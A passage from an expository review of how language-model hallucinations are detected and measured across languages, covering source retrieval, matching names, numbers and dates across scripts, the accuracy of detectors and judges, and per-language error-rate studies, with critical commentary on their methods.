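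Shafayat and colleagues also translated pages from other Wikipedias into English and found that shorter pages gave larger errors. Even for people with unusually long pages, the Swahili pages averaged 866 words after translation, while the English pages on the same people averaged 5,003. Combining the pages from all eight other languages brought the average error close to zero. Combining pages doesn't help when a person has only one short page across all languages, and the method has no way to settle contradictions between pages.

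### Searching the web

A checker can also search beyond Wikipedia. Kim and colleagues first had Gemini Pro judge claims using eight passages from a local Wikipedia page. It judged 55.1% of the claims in GPT-4's Bengali biographies correctly. This rose to 65.7% with 20 passages and 87.8% with Google searches. Background text that GPT-4 wrote from memory worked slightly better than Google in Spanish but much worse in Bengali, where accuracy was 71.1%.

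Web searches mainly helped the judge reject fewer true claims. In GPT-4's Bengali biographies, wrongly rejected claims fell from 44.7% to 10.9% of all claims. But the searches also led the judge to accept more false claims. In Gemini Pro's Arabic biographies, the share of claims it wrongly accepted rose from 4.4% to 11.5%.

A wider search can find a page about something else with the same name. Braslavski and colleagues counted eight Colorado Rivers on English Wikipedia, and 3,293 names in their data shared by more than one river. Pages about the least popular subjects usually contain little information, so the researchers added the Wikipedia pages that link to them. This also avoids confusion over shared names, since a link identifies its target even if the name is ambiguous.

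*LLMpedia* (2026) uses 133 vetted websites in addition to Wikipedia, which has no page for 43% of the subjects the paper covers. It also separates claims that the evidence contradicts from claims for which it finds no evidence. In the hypothetical Bengali case, five claims would be supported, five would lack evidence and none would be contradicted, so the result would no longer look like a 50% error rate.

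### Names, numbers and dates

Even with the right passage, a checker has to recognise the same name, number or date in a different form. Names are hard to match because converting them between scripts loses information. Arabic usually leaves out short vowels, so محمد can become Muhammad, Mohammed or Mohamed. A program that romanises 克洛维, the Chinese name for Clovis, by its Mandarin pronunciation produces "Keluowei", which doesn't match "Clovis".

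Simple romanization rules can also give the wrong letter. In Hindi, a dot above a letter can mark a nasal sound that depends on the next consonant. Roark and colleagues note that people typically write it as *m* in *sampurn* ("complete") but as *n* in *sanskrit*. A program that always writes *m* turns Gandhi into "gamdhi".

Allowing small differences in spelling helps match names, but it can also confuse different ones. "Pepin" and "Pippin" are spellings of the same name and differ by two edits (one changed letter and one added), while "Iran" and "Iraq" differ by only one. It is safer to identify the subject in a database such as Wikidata, which gives each subject a number and lists its names in many languages. Articles in South Asian languages also sometimes give the Latin spelling of a name in brackets.

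Numbers are easier to check. Unicode, the standard that assigns codes to characters, records the value of each digit, so a program can reliably convert ७५१ to 751. Words for large numbers need more care. Hindi has words for 100,000 (*lakh*) and 10 million (*crore*), while Chinese uses 万 for 10,000 and 亿 for 100 million. A population of 1.4 billion is therefore 140 *crore* in Hindi and 14亿 in Chinese.

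Sources can give different years for the same event and both be correct. Thai pages often count years in the Buddhist Era, in which 2024 is 2567. In Taiwan's official calendar, 2024 is year 113. Adding or subtracting a fixed number converts modern dates in these two calendars, but this doesn't work for all others. The Persian year 1403 ran from March 2024 to March 2025, so a page that gives only "1403" could mean either year. The Islamic calendar has a shorter year, and 751, when Pepin became king, overlaps with its years 133 and 134. A checker should treat such a year as a range of dates and check whether the claimed date falls within it.

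Capable model judges can often make these conversions themselves, but only if the search program finds the right passage and the answer isn't discarded before it reaches the judge. Chataigner and colleagues discarded answers that weren't in the requested language. Many of the Llama models' Japanese answers failed this check because they were in Latin letters.

### Two names for one person

A source may also use a different name from the answer, such as a birth name instead of a pseudonym. *Same Entity, Different Script* (Gopal, Patil and colleagues, October 2026) tested whether models recognise such pairs. Names also cause problems when models recall facts, but here the model receives both names and only has to decide whether they belong to the same person.

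The team selected 601 people from Wikidata who have two established names, each with a known spelling in Devanagari and in Latin letters. They wrote both names in Devanagari, both in Latin letters, or one in each, and kept the question the same. As a control, they paired each person with someone else, nearly always of the same occupation, such as Lady Gaga with Reese Witherspoon. The Hindi and Marathi versions cover the same people, but 528 of the 601 pairs are spelled differently in Devanagari.

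The table shows how often Qwen2.5-7B correctly answered that two names belonged to the same person.

| Language of the question | Both names in Devanagari | Devanagari, then Latin | Latin, then Devanagari | Both names in Latin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marathi | 8.5% | 29.4% | 35.0% | 35.1% |
| Hindi | 16.4% | 45.2% | 52.2% | 41.1% |
| English | 28.2% | 61.3% | 66.0% | 56.3% |

Qwen did worst when both names were in Devanagari. With Hindi and English questions, it did better with one name in each script than with both in Latin letters, so the mismatch between scripts wasn't the main problem. A smaller test in Malayalam gave a similar result, with 5.3% when both names were in Malayalam script and 48.8% when both were in Latin letters.

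Qwen also strongly tended to answer "no", and correctly rejected at least 98.6% of the pairs of different people. Google's Gemma 2 2B tended to answer "yes". With Marathi questions and both names in Devanagari, it recognised 91.8% of the matching pairs but rejected only 25.2% of the pairs of different people. If used to check claims, Qwen might reject a true claim because the source uses another name for the person, while Gemma might credit one person with another's achievements.

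Much of Qwen's problem was the threshold at which it answered "yes". When Gopal and colleagues added a constant to its score for "yes", its accuracy on separate Marathi pairs, averaged over matching and non-matching pairs, rose from 52.5% to 87.9%. The task was to match different names for one person, which is harder than matching क्लोविस with "Clovis", so a checker may do better on ordinary spelling differences.

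The team also tried converting the Devanagari names to Latin letters with five automatic schemes. They either replaced the original name with the converted form, so that जॉर्ज इलियट (George Eliot) became "jorja iliyata", or kept the original and added the converted form in brackets. With English questions, Qwen's average accuracy on the two kinds of pairs was 66.7% for the Devanagari names alone. Replacing them lowered it to between 55.0% and 57.9%, depending on the scheme, while adding the converted names in brackets raised it to between 67.1% and 73.3%. With the established Latin spellings, it was 78.1%.

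The brackets didn't always help. The team tested three models with questions in three languages, but Llama often failed to follow the answer format in Marathi and Hindi. Replacing the name lowered accuracy under every scheme in five of the other seven combinations of model and language. Adding it in brackets raised accuracy under every scheme in three and lowered it in three.

The automatic schemes probably failed because they rarely produced a familiar name, matching the established Latin spelling for fewer than 5% of names. They did shorten the average name from 16.5 tokens to about 8–10, so splitting names into many tokens can't be the whole problem. A checker would do better to look up the established spelling in Wikidata than to generate one. Lookup is harder for people known only locally, who may have no recorded Latin spelling and whom English sources are most likely to leave out.

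## How well automatic detectors and judges work by language

When Gopal and colleagues changed the threshold at which Qwen2.5-7B answered "yes", it became much better at matching Marathi names. The model already had most of the information it needed. A detector that scores badly in some language may also have the information and use it badly, or it may not have it at all. What a detector needs depends on its type:

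- An uncertainty method works only if the answering model was less sure of its mistakes.
- A trained encoder is a fairly small model that reads an answer beside a source passage and marks the unsupported tokens. It needs labelled examples and enough earlier training on the language.
- A classifier on internal states uses activations, the numbers that a model computes while it processes text. It needs labelled examples and direct access to the model, which rules out closed models such as GPT-4.
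- A prompted judge needs no training, but it has to know the facts or find them in a source, and it must not lean too far towards "true" or "false".

### How PsiloQA got its labels

Few languages have enough human labels to train a detector. Rykov, Petrushina and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Lie, We Learn*, therefore used GPT-4o to label PsiloQA, a set of answers in the 14 languages of Mu-SHROOM. They built it in four steps:

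1. GPT-4o read a Wikipedia passage and wrote three questions of different difficulty, with answers.
2. Other models, 24 in total, answered the questions without seeing the passage. Their mistakes are therefore real ones, not inserted ones.
3. GPT-4o compared each answer with the passage and the expected answer, and put tags around the wrong words.
4. Simple rules removed answers with broken tags or altered wording. Another model removed refusals, subjective questions and questions that made no sense without the passage.

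The training set has 63,792 answers and the test set 2,897. The team estimates that labelling with GPT-4o cost $535, or less than one cent per answer. Nearly 23,000 of the answers are in English and about 1,500 in German.

Three people marked errors in 100 of the English test answers. Their annotations had an average pairwise IoU of 0.77, and GPT-4o's labels had an IoU of 0.71 with the text that at least one of them had marked. GPT-4o therefore came close to a human annotator in English. Nobody checked its labels in the other 13 languages, where it may be less reliable.

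Rykov and colleagues trained mmBERT, a multilingual encoder, on GPT-4o's labels in PsiloQA and tested it on Mu-SHROOM's human labels. The results are indirect evidence of how good GPT-4o's labels are, because a detector trained on poor labels in a language should do badly there. The table gives mmBERT's IoU beside the score for marking every character as wrong.

| Language | Trained on that language only | Trained on all 14 languages | Marking everything |
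|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0.27 |
| Italian | 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.28 |
| English | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.35 |
| Spanish | 0.31 | 0.45 | 0.19 |
| Chinese | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.48 |

The Hindi labels look good by this test, but in Chinese the detector did worse than marking all of the text would have. The length of the marks may explain this more than their accuracy does. GPT-4o had instructions to mark precisely, and most of its spans are shorter than five words, while the Mu-SHROOM annotators marked almost half of the Chinese text. Even so, the result gives little support to the Chinese labels.

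### Encoders, uncertainty methods and prompted models

Besides IoU, Rykov and colleagues report average precision (AP). A program ranks the characters from most to least suspicious, calculates the precision each time it reaches a wrong character, and averages the results. If the two wrong characters in an answer rank first and third, the precisions are 1/1 and 2/3, so the AP is 0.83. A random ranking scores roughly the share of characters that are wrong, so languages with a larger share have a higher baseline.

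The table shows the AP of four detectors on PsiloQA. Focus is an uncertainty method that adjusts each token's uncertainty to account for the uncertainty of earlier tokens. Qwen2.5-32B received three worked examples in its prompt. The last column shows results for a version of FActScore with GPT-4o as the judge.

| Language | Focus | mmBERT | Qwen2.5-32B | FActScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.64 | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.62 |
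| Spanish | 0.62 | 0.85 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| Swedish | 0.56 | 0.84 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Hindi | 0.60 | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.50 |
| Catalan | 0.40 | 0.77 | 0.68 | 0.45 |
| Finnish | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Persian | 0.47 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Italian | 0.48 | 0.74 | 0.58 | 0.70 |
| Chinese | 0.53 | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.59 |
| French | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| Arabic | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| Czech | 0.44 | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.59 |
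| Basque | 0.53 | 0.65 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| German | 0.33 | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.43 |

The encoder did best in 11 of the 14 languages. Its average AP was 0.75 both in the ten Latin-script languages and in the other four. This similarity across scripts depends on the encoder's earlier training. ModernBERT, an encoder first trained mainly on English text, averaged 0.68 in the Latin-script languages and 0.63 in the others after training on the same PsiloQA answers. An existing detector trained only on English answers scored 0.54 in English, 0.33 in Hindi and 0.31 in Chinese.

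Training mmBERT on all the languages together raised its AP in each one, by 0.15 in Basque and 0.14 in Arabic, compared with 0.02 in English. Languages with few labels can evidently benefit from labels in other languages and scripts.

GPT-4o labelled both the encoder's training examples and the test, which gave the encoder an advantage over the other detectors. It could learn GPT-4o's labelling patterns, such as how much of a wrong phrase to mark. This advantage can't fully explain the encoder's results, at least in English, because on Mu-SHROOM's human labels mmBERT had an IoU of 0.59 after training on the English part of PsiloQA and 0.40 after training on RAGTruth, a smaller set labelled by people.

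The uncertainty methods were much weaker at finding where errors start and end. Rykov and colleagues tested Focus, CCP and the plain probability of each token, choosing a threshold for each language. All three got exactly the same IoU in English (0.457), Finnish (0.531), Hindi (0.435) and Czech (0.337), probably because the thresholds were so low that every method marked whole answers. If so, more of the Finnish text is wrong than in the other languages, which would help explain why Focus has its highest AP in Finnish. CCP, which did better in English than in the other languages of MUCH, had a lower AP than Focus in 12 of the 14 languages.

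The prompted models had no consistent weakness in non-Latin scripts. Qwen had its highest AP in Chinese, followed by Hindi, but its lowest in Arabic, just below Spanish. FActScore was better in Persian than in English. It located errors poorly, with an IoU between 0.10 and 0.44, probably because it judges whole claims before identifying the wrong words in them.

### Classifiers on a model's internal states

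In *MultiHaluDet*, Alvi, Sayeedi and Sayeedi (2026) looked for signs of error in the activations of two older models, Mistral 7B and Llama 2 7B. They gave the models questions with ready-made answers from two datasets, in one of which half the answers were false. They recorded how the activations changed from one layer (a stage of the model's processing) to the next, then trained a set of classifiers to tell the true answers from the false ones.

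The team used Gemini 2.5 Flash to translate two English datasets into French, Bengali and Amharic. The table shows the ROC-AUC with Mistral 7B and the best result among the competing detectors.

| Language | HaluEval | Best competitor | TriviaQA | Best competitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.984 | 0.954 | 0.983 | 0.851 |
| French | 0.962 | 0.921 | 0.955 | 0.813 |
| Bengali | 0.891 | 0.784 | 0.876 | 0.692 |
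| Amharic | 0.785 | 0.623 | 0.758 | 0.541 |

The scores on TriviaQA may be too high. Its correct answers come from the dataset, while a small model, Gemma 2 2B, wrote the false ones. A classifier could partly learn to recognise Gemma's style instead of its errors. Translation may blur that difference in style, which would also lower the scores outside English. Native speakers checked a sample of the Bengali translations, but the team checked the French and Amharic ones only by translating a sample back into English.

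Alvi and colleagues have another explanation for the low Amharic scores: the two models struggle to recall facts in Amharic, so their activations contain less information for a detector to use. This is plausible, but they didn't measure how much either model knows in Amharic.

### Whether detectors lose as much as the models

In *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?*, Datta, Chilukuri and colleagues (2026) measured both. They tested four Mistral and Llama models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, in English, German, Hindi, Bengali and Urdu. About 7,400 questions per language asked for the capital, country or official language of a place. For example, Llama 70B correctly named Mertzon as the seat of Irion County, Texas, in English and German, but answered "Erie, Pennsylvania" in Urdu. Another 5,000 or so were multiple-choice exam questions, which were not available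 in Urdu.

Their best detector was a small classifier that reads the activations at the first token of the answer. They trained it separately for each language and type of question. The table compares its ROC-AUC with the models' accuracy, averaged over the four models.

| Questions | Accuracy, English | Accuracy, Bengali | ROC-AUC, English | ROC-AUC, Bengali |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals | 77% | 28% | 0.79 | 0.74 |
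| Countries | 78% | 28% | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| Official languages | 81% | 31% | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| Science exams | 61% | 42% | 0.80 | 0.66 |
| Humanities exams | 66% | 42% | 0.79 | 0.62 |

Datta and colleagues compare the two losses with a logarithm:

TPHR = log₁₀(loss in accuracy / loss in ROC-AUC).

Both losses are in points on a scale from 0 to 100. For capitals in Bengali, the models lost 49 points and the detector lost 5, so the ratio is about 10 and the TPHR is about 1. The team concludes that detectors lose much less than models do in languages with little text.

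That comparison makes the detectors look more robust than they are, because guessing gives them a ROC-AUC of 0.5, not 0. When the detector's score on the humanities questions fell from 0.79 in English to 0.62, it lost 59% of its advantage over guessing (0.17 of 0.29), although only 22% of its raw score. The models' accuracy on the same questions fell from 66% to 42%. Since guessing among four options gives 25%, they also lost 59% of their advantage. On the science exams, the detector lost 47% of its advantage and the models lost 53% of theirs. The detector still held up much better than the models on the questions about places, where it lost between 3% and 17% of its advantage and the models lost more than 60% of their accuracy.

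When a model knows less in a language, detectors work less well on exam questions but almost as well on questions about places. One likely reason is that questions about places have many more possible answers. A model that doesn't know a capital will almost never guess it, so a detector only has to recognise that the model doesn't know. In a four-option multiple-choice exam, a quarter of the guesses are right, and a detector can't identify them from the activations.

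Datta and colleagues offer a different reason: a detector has only two options, while a model chooses from a large vocabulary. They found that the model's first-token probabilities were much more spread out in Urdu than in English, while the detector's were about equally spread in both. But the spread of a detector's probabilities shows how confident it is, not how often it is right.

The team also tested two methods that ask the model the same question 20 times and check whether the answers agree. SelfCheckGPT compares the wording of the answers, and semantic entropy compares their meaning. Both were less accurate than the classifier on average. For capitals, semantic entropy had a ROC-AUC of 0.71 in English, 0.61 in Bengali and 0.59 in Urdu. Both methods were close to guessing on Bengali exams and not much better in English.

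Some of the models' apparent losses in accuracy outside English are grading errors. The grading program counted an answer as correct only if it contained the exact text of the reference answer. People who checked its grades for Llama 70B's answers about capitals agreed with 90% of them in English, 82% in Bengali and 80% in Hindi and Urdu. Most disagreements outside English involved correct names spelled differently from the reference, such as two Bengali spellings of Kingstown. The detectors were trained on these faulty labels, which probably lowered their scores as well.

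### Why English training doesn't carry over

The classifiers of Datta and colleagues performed well only when they were trained on examples in the language they were checking. The table shows the average ROC-AUC on capitals for a version that uses another part of the activations.

| Training examples | German | Hindi | Bengali | Urdu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same language | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
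| English only | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| All five languages | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.67 |

As a simplified example of how this can happen, suppose a single number sums up the activations for each answer. In English, false answers lie around −5 and correct ones around 5. In Urdu, false answers lie around 10 and correct ones around −10. The two groups are easy to separate in both languages, but a rule learned from English gets nearly every Urdu answer wrong. A low score for a detector trained on English therefore doesn't show that the model lacks information in Urdu. Precision and recall measured in English are also a poor basis for correcting error rates in Urdu.

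### Judging single statements

Asking a model whether a statement is true tests its knowledge and its judgement together. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) did this in *Poly-FEVER* with 77,973 English claims about general knowledge, climate and science, which they machine-translated into ten other languages. GPT-3.5 correctly judged 65.9% of the claims in English, 58.3% in Chinese, 47.5% in Amharic and 45.5% in Arabic. Guessing would give about 50% if true and false claims were equally common.

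The team also counted Google results for the claims in each language, and found that accuracy tended to be higher in languages with more results. But the wording of the prompt mattered as much as the language. A revised prompt raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 45.5% to 60.5% in Arabic and lowered it from 55.7% to 41.3% in Tamil, and differences in the model's knowledge can't explain either change. Llama 2 70B scored only 19.5% in Tamil, far below guessing, which suggests that many of its replies weren't usable verdicts. These models are now old, so the exact figures are a poor guide to current ones.

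Overall accuracy can also hide a tendency to favor one verdict. *SWORD* (Park, Kang and colleagues, 2026) took 500 facts from Wikidata and made four false versions of each by replacing one of the two things the fact connects. For the fact that Pepin's father was Charles Martel, a plausible replacement could give "Clovis's father was Charles Martel", and a random one "Baltimore's father was Charles Martel". Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote each true and false version as a sentence in English, German, French, Spanish, Italian, Portuguese, Korean and Japanese, for 20,000 statements in total.

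The table shows how often four models accepted the true statements and rejected the false ones that had a plausible new subject. The averages are calculated from the published figures.

| Model | English, true | English, false | English, average | Korean, true | Korean, false | Korean, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 80.1% | 76.7% | 78.4% | 88.4% | 29.4% | 58.9% |
| Mistral Nemo | 79.2% | 75.0% | 77.1% | 76.0% | 52.2% | 64.1% |
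| Qwen3-8B | 60.8% | 84.2% | 72.5% | 40.1% | 88.0% | 64.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 75.4% | 86.8% | 81.1% | 67.2% | 84.8% | 76.0% |

Llama called most Korean statements true, whether they were or not, so a test with only true statements would show it doing better in Korean than in English. Qwen had the opposite bias and rejected more than half of the true Korean statements. Park and colleagues attribute Qwen's lack of a gap on false statements to this bias, not to equal skill in both languages. Qwen's average, which is 8 points lower in Korean than in English, confirms this. Gemini had the smallest gap, but it also wrote the statements.

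In 59 of 80 comparisons, the models rejected plausible falsehoods at least as often as absurd ones. Park and colleagues suggest that models rely on how familiar a combination of names is, and become erratic when the combination is very unusual.

They also argue that script isn't the main cause of the gap, because Korean and Japanese have different writing systems and had similar results. This evidence is weak by itself, since the other six languages all use Latin letters. Two other results support the argument better. Llama rejected only 55.6% of the plausible falsehoods in German, 21 points less than in English, although both languages use the same script. In a smaller Arabic test, Llama rejected 32.1% and Mistral Nemo 60.3%, so the two models performed very differently on the same script. Llama 3.1 doesn't officially support Korean or Japanese, which may partly explain its results in those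 languages.

### Information that a model has but doesn't use

Ahmad, Seyedin and colleagues (2026), in *Fair Fact-Checking*, tested whether models contain information about a claim's truth that their verdicts don't reflect. They used 1,500 claims in eight languages, such as "Colorado shares border with Wyoming", and eight models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. For each claim, they took the difference between the model's scores for TRUE and FALSE as the next word, then calculated the ROC-AUC from these differences. A model's constant preference for one of the words doesn't affect this measure.

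The eight models' average score was 0.87 in English, 0.86 in German, 0.85 in Polish and Russian, 0.83 in Portuguese, 0.80 in Turkish, 0.79 in Chinese and 0.75 in Arabic. The average was higher in Russian than in Portuguese and Turkish, which use Latin letters. Three models account for most of the gap between Arabic and the other languages, with Arabic scores of 0.52, 0.59 and 0.64, while the other five scored between 0.83 and 0.88.

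Ahmad and colleagues also measured how many correct verdicts survive translation. Their directional consistency is the share of the claims a model judges correctly in English that it also judges correctly in the other language:

consistency = P(right in the other language | right in English).

The measure is the share of claims judged correctly in English that the same model also judges correctly in the other language. Counting all matching verdicts would reward a model for making the same mistake in both languages. The average was 84.3%, so the models lost about one in six of their correct English verdicts. The measure ignores claims that a model gets right only in the other language.

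To see what information the models had, the team trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads the activations at one layer. They trained it on half of the claims and tested it on the other half. The probe reached a ROC-AUC of 0.935 in English and 0.910 in the other languages, while the models' own verdicts reached 0.870 and 0.823. The gap was clearest for Llama 3B in Arabic, where the probe scored 0.871 and the model's verdicts scored 0.523, barely better than guessing.

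On these figures, the gap of about 0.046 between English and the other languages has two parts. The probe did 0.026 worse outside English, so the models contain somewhat less information in those languages. The other 0.021 arises because the verdicts fall further short of the probe outside English (by 0.086) than in English (by 0.066). By this estimate, missing knowledge explains a little over half of the gap. The split is approximate, partly because the published average appears to leave out DeepSeek 67B's low Arabic score, which would widen the gap to 0.050.

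A probe can find information that the model would never use, so the team also tried to make the models use it. Their method, RoSh, moves the activations for a claim to where the model would have them in English:

h ← (h − μ_L)R + μ_EN.

Here h is the list of activations, μ_L and μ_EN are the average activations for the other language and English, and R is a rotation. The team calculated R from 750 claims in both languages and applied the correction at up to three layers, without changing the model. A rotation doesn't change the distances between claims, so it can't add information about which ones are true.

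RoSh raised Llama 3B's score in Arabic from 0.523 to 0.841. Across all models and languages, the average score rose from 0.820 to 0.853, and directional consistency rose from 84.3% to 87.7%. When the team calculated the rotation from mismatched pairs of claims, the average score fell to 0.621, so the improvement depends on matching the right claims. RoSh helped less in some cases. For example, it raised DeepSeek's Arabic score only from 0.642 to 0.658.

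The test covers a narrow range of knowledge, since 573 of the 1,500 claims are about twin cities. The models also had to answer with the English words TRUE and FALSE in every language, which may have made their verdicts worse outside English. Some of the Polish claims lack case endings because they come from templates.

A tokenizer fault nearly produced a much larger gap. One model initially loaded with a tokenizer that silently deleted all non-Latin text, so every Arabic, Chinese and Russian prompt was empty, and the model would have seemed to know nothing in those languages. Ahmad and colleagues now convert each prompt into tokens and back, and run the test only if the text is unchanged.

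## Measured error rates by language

Researchers can estimate a language's error rate even with a detector that misses many of the errors, if they know what share it misses. Obaid ul Islam and colleagues did this for 30 languages, in a study they revised in February 2026, and found no link between a language's error rate and the amount of text it has online. Studies that used school questions and election questions, however, found clear gaps between languages.

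### The MFAVA data

Obaid ul Islam and colleagues built MFAVA, a multilingual version of an English dataset called FAVA, to measure how well a detector works in each language. They started from 300 questions. For each language, GPT-4 wrote answers of three to five sentences, then inserted six kinds of error: wrong names or numbers, wrong relations, contradictions of known facts, inventions, unverifiable statements and opinions. According to the published totals, it inserted about 4.7 errors per answer. The silver labels come from GPT-4's record of where it inserted the errors.

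People also labelled the answers in Arabic, Chinese, German, Russian and Turkish, without seeing GPT-4's labels. These gold labels cost $4,581 for five languages, while GPT-4's silver labels cost about $2,310 for all 30. On average, the annotators agreed more with GPT-4 than with one another, partly because of how the team selected people and labels. It hired only people who reached 40% agreement with GPT-4 in a screening test. Where five people had labelled the same answers, it kept the labels of the person who agreed most with GPT-4.

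The annotators rated 40.5% of the errors they marked as likely or very likely to fool a reader and 46.5% as unlikely or very unlikely to do so. Many of the inserted errors may therefore be easier to detect than a model's own mistakes.

The detector, a version of Meta's Llama 3 8B, reads a reference text and then marks the tokens of an answer that look false or unsupported. The team trained it on about 30,000 English examples from FAVA, machine-translated into every language. A single detector trained on all 30 languages worked better than separate detectors for each language. In Arabic, for example, its F1 score on the human labels was 61.6%, compared with 54.4% for a detector trained only on Arabic.

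### From flagged tokens to an error rate

Let H be the number of tokens that the detector flags and N the number of tokens in all the answers. If its precision is P, it has found P × H false tokens, and if its recall is R, the total number of false tokens is P × H / R. Dividing by N gives the error rate:

rate = (P × H) / (R × N).

Suppose the detector flags 1,000 of 10,000 tokens with a precision of 0.6, so 600 of the flagged tokens are false. If its recall is 0.5, those 600 are half of all the false tokens, so the total is 1,200 and the corrected rate is 12%. If its recall is 0.8, the total is 750 and the corrected rate is 7.5%. The uncorrected rate is 10% in both cases.

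The size of the correction depends only on the ratio of precision to recall. In Hindi, both are about 68% on the silver labels, so the detector's false alarms and misses cancel out and the rate hardly changes.

### Rates in 30 languages

For the main study, the team picked 25,685 articles at random from the 30 Wikipedias, leaving out short articles and those with few edits. GPT-4 wrote up to two questions about each article, 51,133 in total. Most languages have between 1,000 and 2,000 questions, but Hindi has only 367. Eleven open models with about 2 to 9 billion parameters answered the questions.

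Averaged over all languages, the models' error rates ranged from about 7% to 12% of tokens. Google's two Gemma 2 models had the lowest rates, and the 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5 had the highest. Smaller models generally had higher error rates. Models that officially support more languages also tended to have higher rates, with a correlation of 0.88. The p-value of 0.049 implies that this correlation was calculated from only five data points, one of which is Gemma, which officially supports only English.

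Error rates ranged from 5.8% in Sindhi, whose Wikipedia has only about 18,000 articles, to 16.8% in Hebrew. Obaid ul Islam and colleagues found no correlation between a language's error rate and either its number of Wikipedia articles or its share of Common Crawl, a large collection of web pages that many developers use for training. Models wrote longer answers in languages they handled better, so those answers contained more false tokens, but not at a higher rate.

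### How much the correction matters

Hebrew's high rate comes largely from the correction. On the Hebrew silver labels, the detector's precision is 83% but its recall is only 33%, so each flagged token counts as about 2.5 false ones, compared with about 1.2 in Sindhi. Dividing the published rates by these factors suggests that the detector flagged about 6.7% of the Hebrew tokens and 4.9% of the Sindhi ones. If its recall in Hebrew were 69%, as in Sindhi, the Hebrew estimate would be about 8%.

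The correction may be right, since the detector could actually miss two-thirds of the errors in Hebrew. But Hebrew's corrected rank depends on a recall figure measured on about 300 answers with inserted errors, and no one has checked that figure against human labels.

The team defends the silver labels by comparing them with the gold ones in the five languages that have both. They estimated the rates of three models in each language with both kinds of labels, and the 15 pairs of estimates had a correlation of 0.83. This correlation is weaker evidence than it seems, because changing the labels multiplies all three models' rates in a language by the same number, so the 15 pairs provide only five tests of the correction.

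| Language | P/R, silver labels | P/R, gold labels | Effect of gold labels on the rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 1.04 | 0.79 | −25% |
| Russian | 1.08 | 0.92 | −15% |
| Chinese | 1.21 | 1.31 | +8% |
| Arabic | 1.25 | 1.39 | +11% |
| Turkish | 1.07 | 1.19 | +11% |

These changes are large enough to alter a ranking. With gold labels, one model's rate in German falls from 11.5% to 8.7%, and one model's rate in Turkish rises from 11.8% to 13.2%. The correlation is still high because rates differ so much across models and languages. With silver labels, for example, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 has a rate of 4.0% in Arabic, and Aya has a rate of 13.6% in Russian. All five languages have plenty of text online, so the comparison can't show whether silver labels work for a language with little, such as Sindhi.

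The formula also assumes that the detector's precision is the same on real answers as on MFAVA. Precision normally falls when errors are rarer, because there is more correct text to flag by mistake. Suppose a detector finds 80% of false tokens and wrongly flags 5% of correct ones. In test answers where 40% of the tokens are false, its precision is 91%. In real answers where 10% are false, it flags 12.5% of the tokens, and the formula gives

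0.125 × 0.91 / 0.80 = 14%,

although the true rate is 10%. Using the share of correct tokens that the detector wrongly flags, instead of its precision, avoids this problem: (0.125 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05) = 10%. The size of the bias can differ between languages, so it could change their order as well as raise all the rates.

### What a rate per token leaves out

Obaid ul Islam and colleagues measured whether the statements in an answer were correct, but not whether the answer contained what the user needed. An answer of "I don't know" has an error rate of zero, and a model can lower its rate by repeating a correct sentence. The team read 60 of Aya's answers in German and Arabic and found repeated words or sentences in 10% and "I don't know" in 5%. They reported no such check for Sindhi, so a low error rate there could mean that the answers were accurate or that they were uninformative.

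The way a tokenizer splits a script can also change the error rate if names split differently from other words. Suppose an answer has nine correct words of one token each and one wrong name. If the name takes two tokens, the error rate is 2/11, or 18%. If it takes six, the rate is 6/15, or 40%. If every word in a language takes three times as many tokens, the rate stays the same, because the false and correct tokens both triple.

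The detector also compared each answer with only the introduction of the Wikipedia article and was trained to mark unverifiable statements. It could therefore count a true detail from later in the article as an error. Each language had its own questions, and nobody has shown that the Sindhi ones were as hard as the Hebrew ones.

The study leaves out some of the languages where the gaps might be largest. The team considered Amharic, Aymara, Hausa and Tamil, but GPT-4 and Gemini wrote them too poorly to produce the silver labels. Excluding these languages makes it harder to detect a link between error rates and the amount of text in each language.

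### School questions in 12 languages

Berman, Kansal and Liu (2025), in *Facts Do Care About Your Language*, did find such a link, but they measured omissions as well as errors. They put 54 questions from middle and high school subjects to the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1. The languages were English, French, Arabic, Persian, Hebrew, Hindi, Nepali, Chinese, Japanese, Haitian Creole, Māori and Tulu, a language of southern India. Each question had a list of words that a good answer should contain, such as "sunlight", "carbon dioxide" and "glucose" for "What is photosynthesis?"

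Bilingual evaluators checked the answers in four of the languages. They counted the expected words and gave each answer an incorrectness score from 1 (nothing false) to 3 (clearly false).

| Model and language | Expected words present | Incorrectness |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, English | 94% | 1.04 |
| Llama 8B, Hindi | 51% | 1.50 |
| Llama 8B, Hebrew | 27% | 1.93 |
| Llama 70B, English | 97% | 1.09 |
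| Llama 70B, Persian | 87% | 1.06 |
| Llama 70B, Hindi | 77% | 1.13 |
| Llama 70B, Hebrew | 69% | 1.44 |

The smaller model left out more and made more mistakes in Hindi and Hebrew than in English. For the larger model, the share of expected words was 20 points lower in Hindi answers than in English ones, but the Hindi answers were almost as correct. Its Persian answers also left out more than its English ones but were slightly more correct. A study that counted only false statements would have found almost no gap between English and these two languages for the larger model, though it would still have found one for Hebrew.

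Across languages, answers tended to contain more of the expected words when the language had more speakers, with correlations of 0.43 for the smaller model and 0.46 for the larger one. Berman and colleagues report extremely small p-values, but their calculation treats every answer as separate evidence, although the answers come from only 12 languages. The number of speakers is also a rough guide to the amount of training text.

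The scoring may favour English. One question asks for the difference between a simile and a metaphor, and the expected words are "like" and "as". These words mark similes in English, but a good answer about Hindi or Chinese similes might give different ones. For the automatic scores, the team also machine-translated answers into English, which could replace an expected word with a synonym.

### Election questions in English and Spanish

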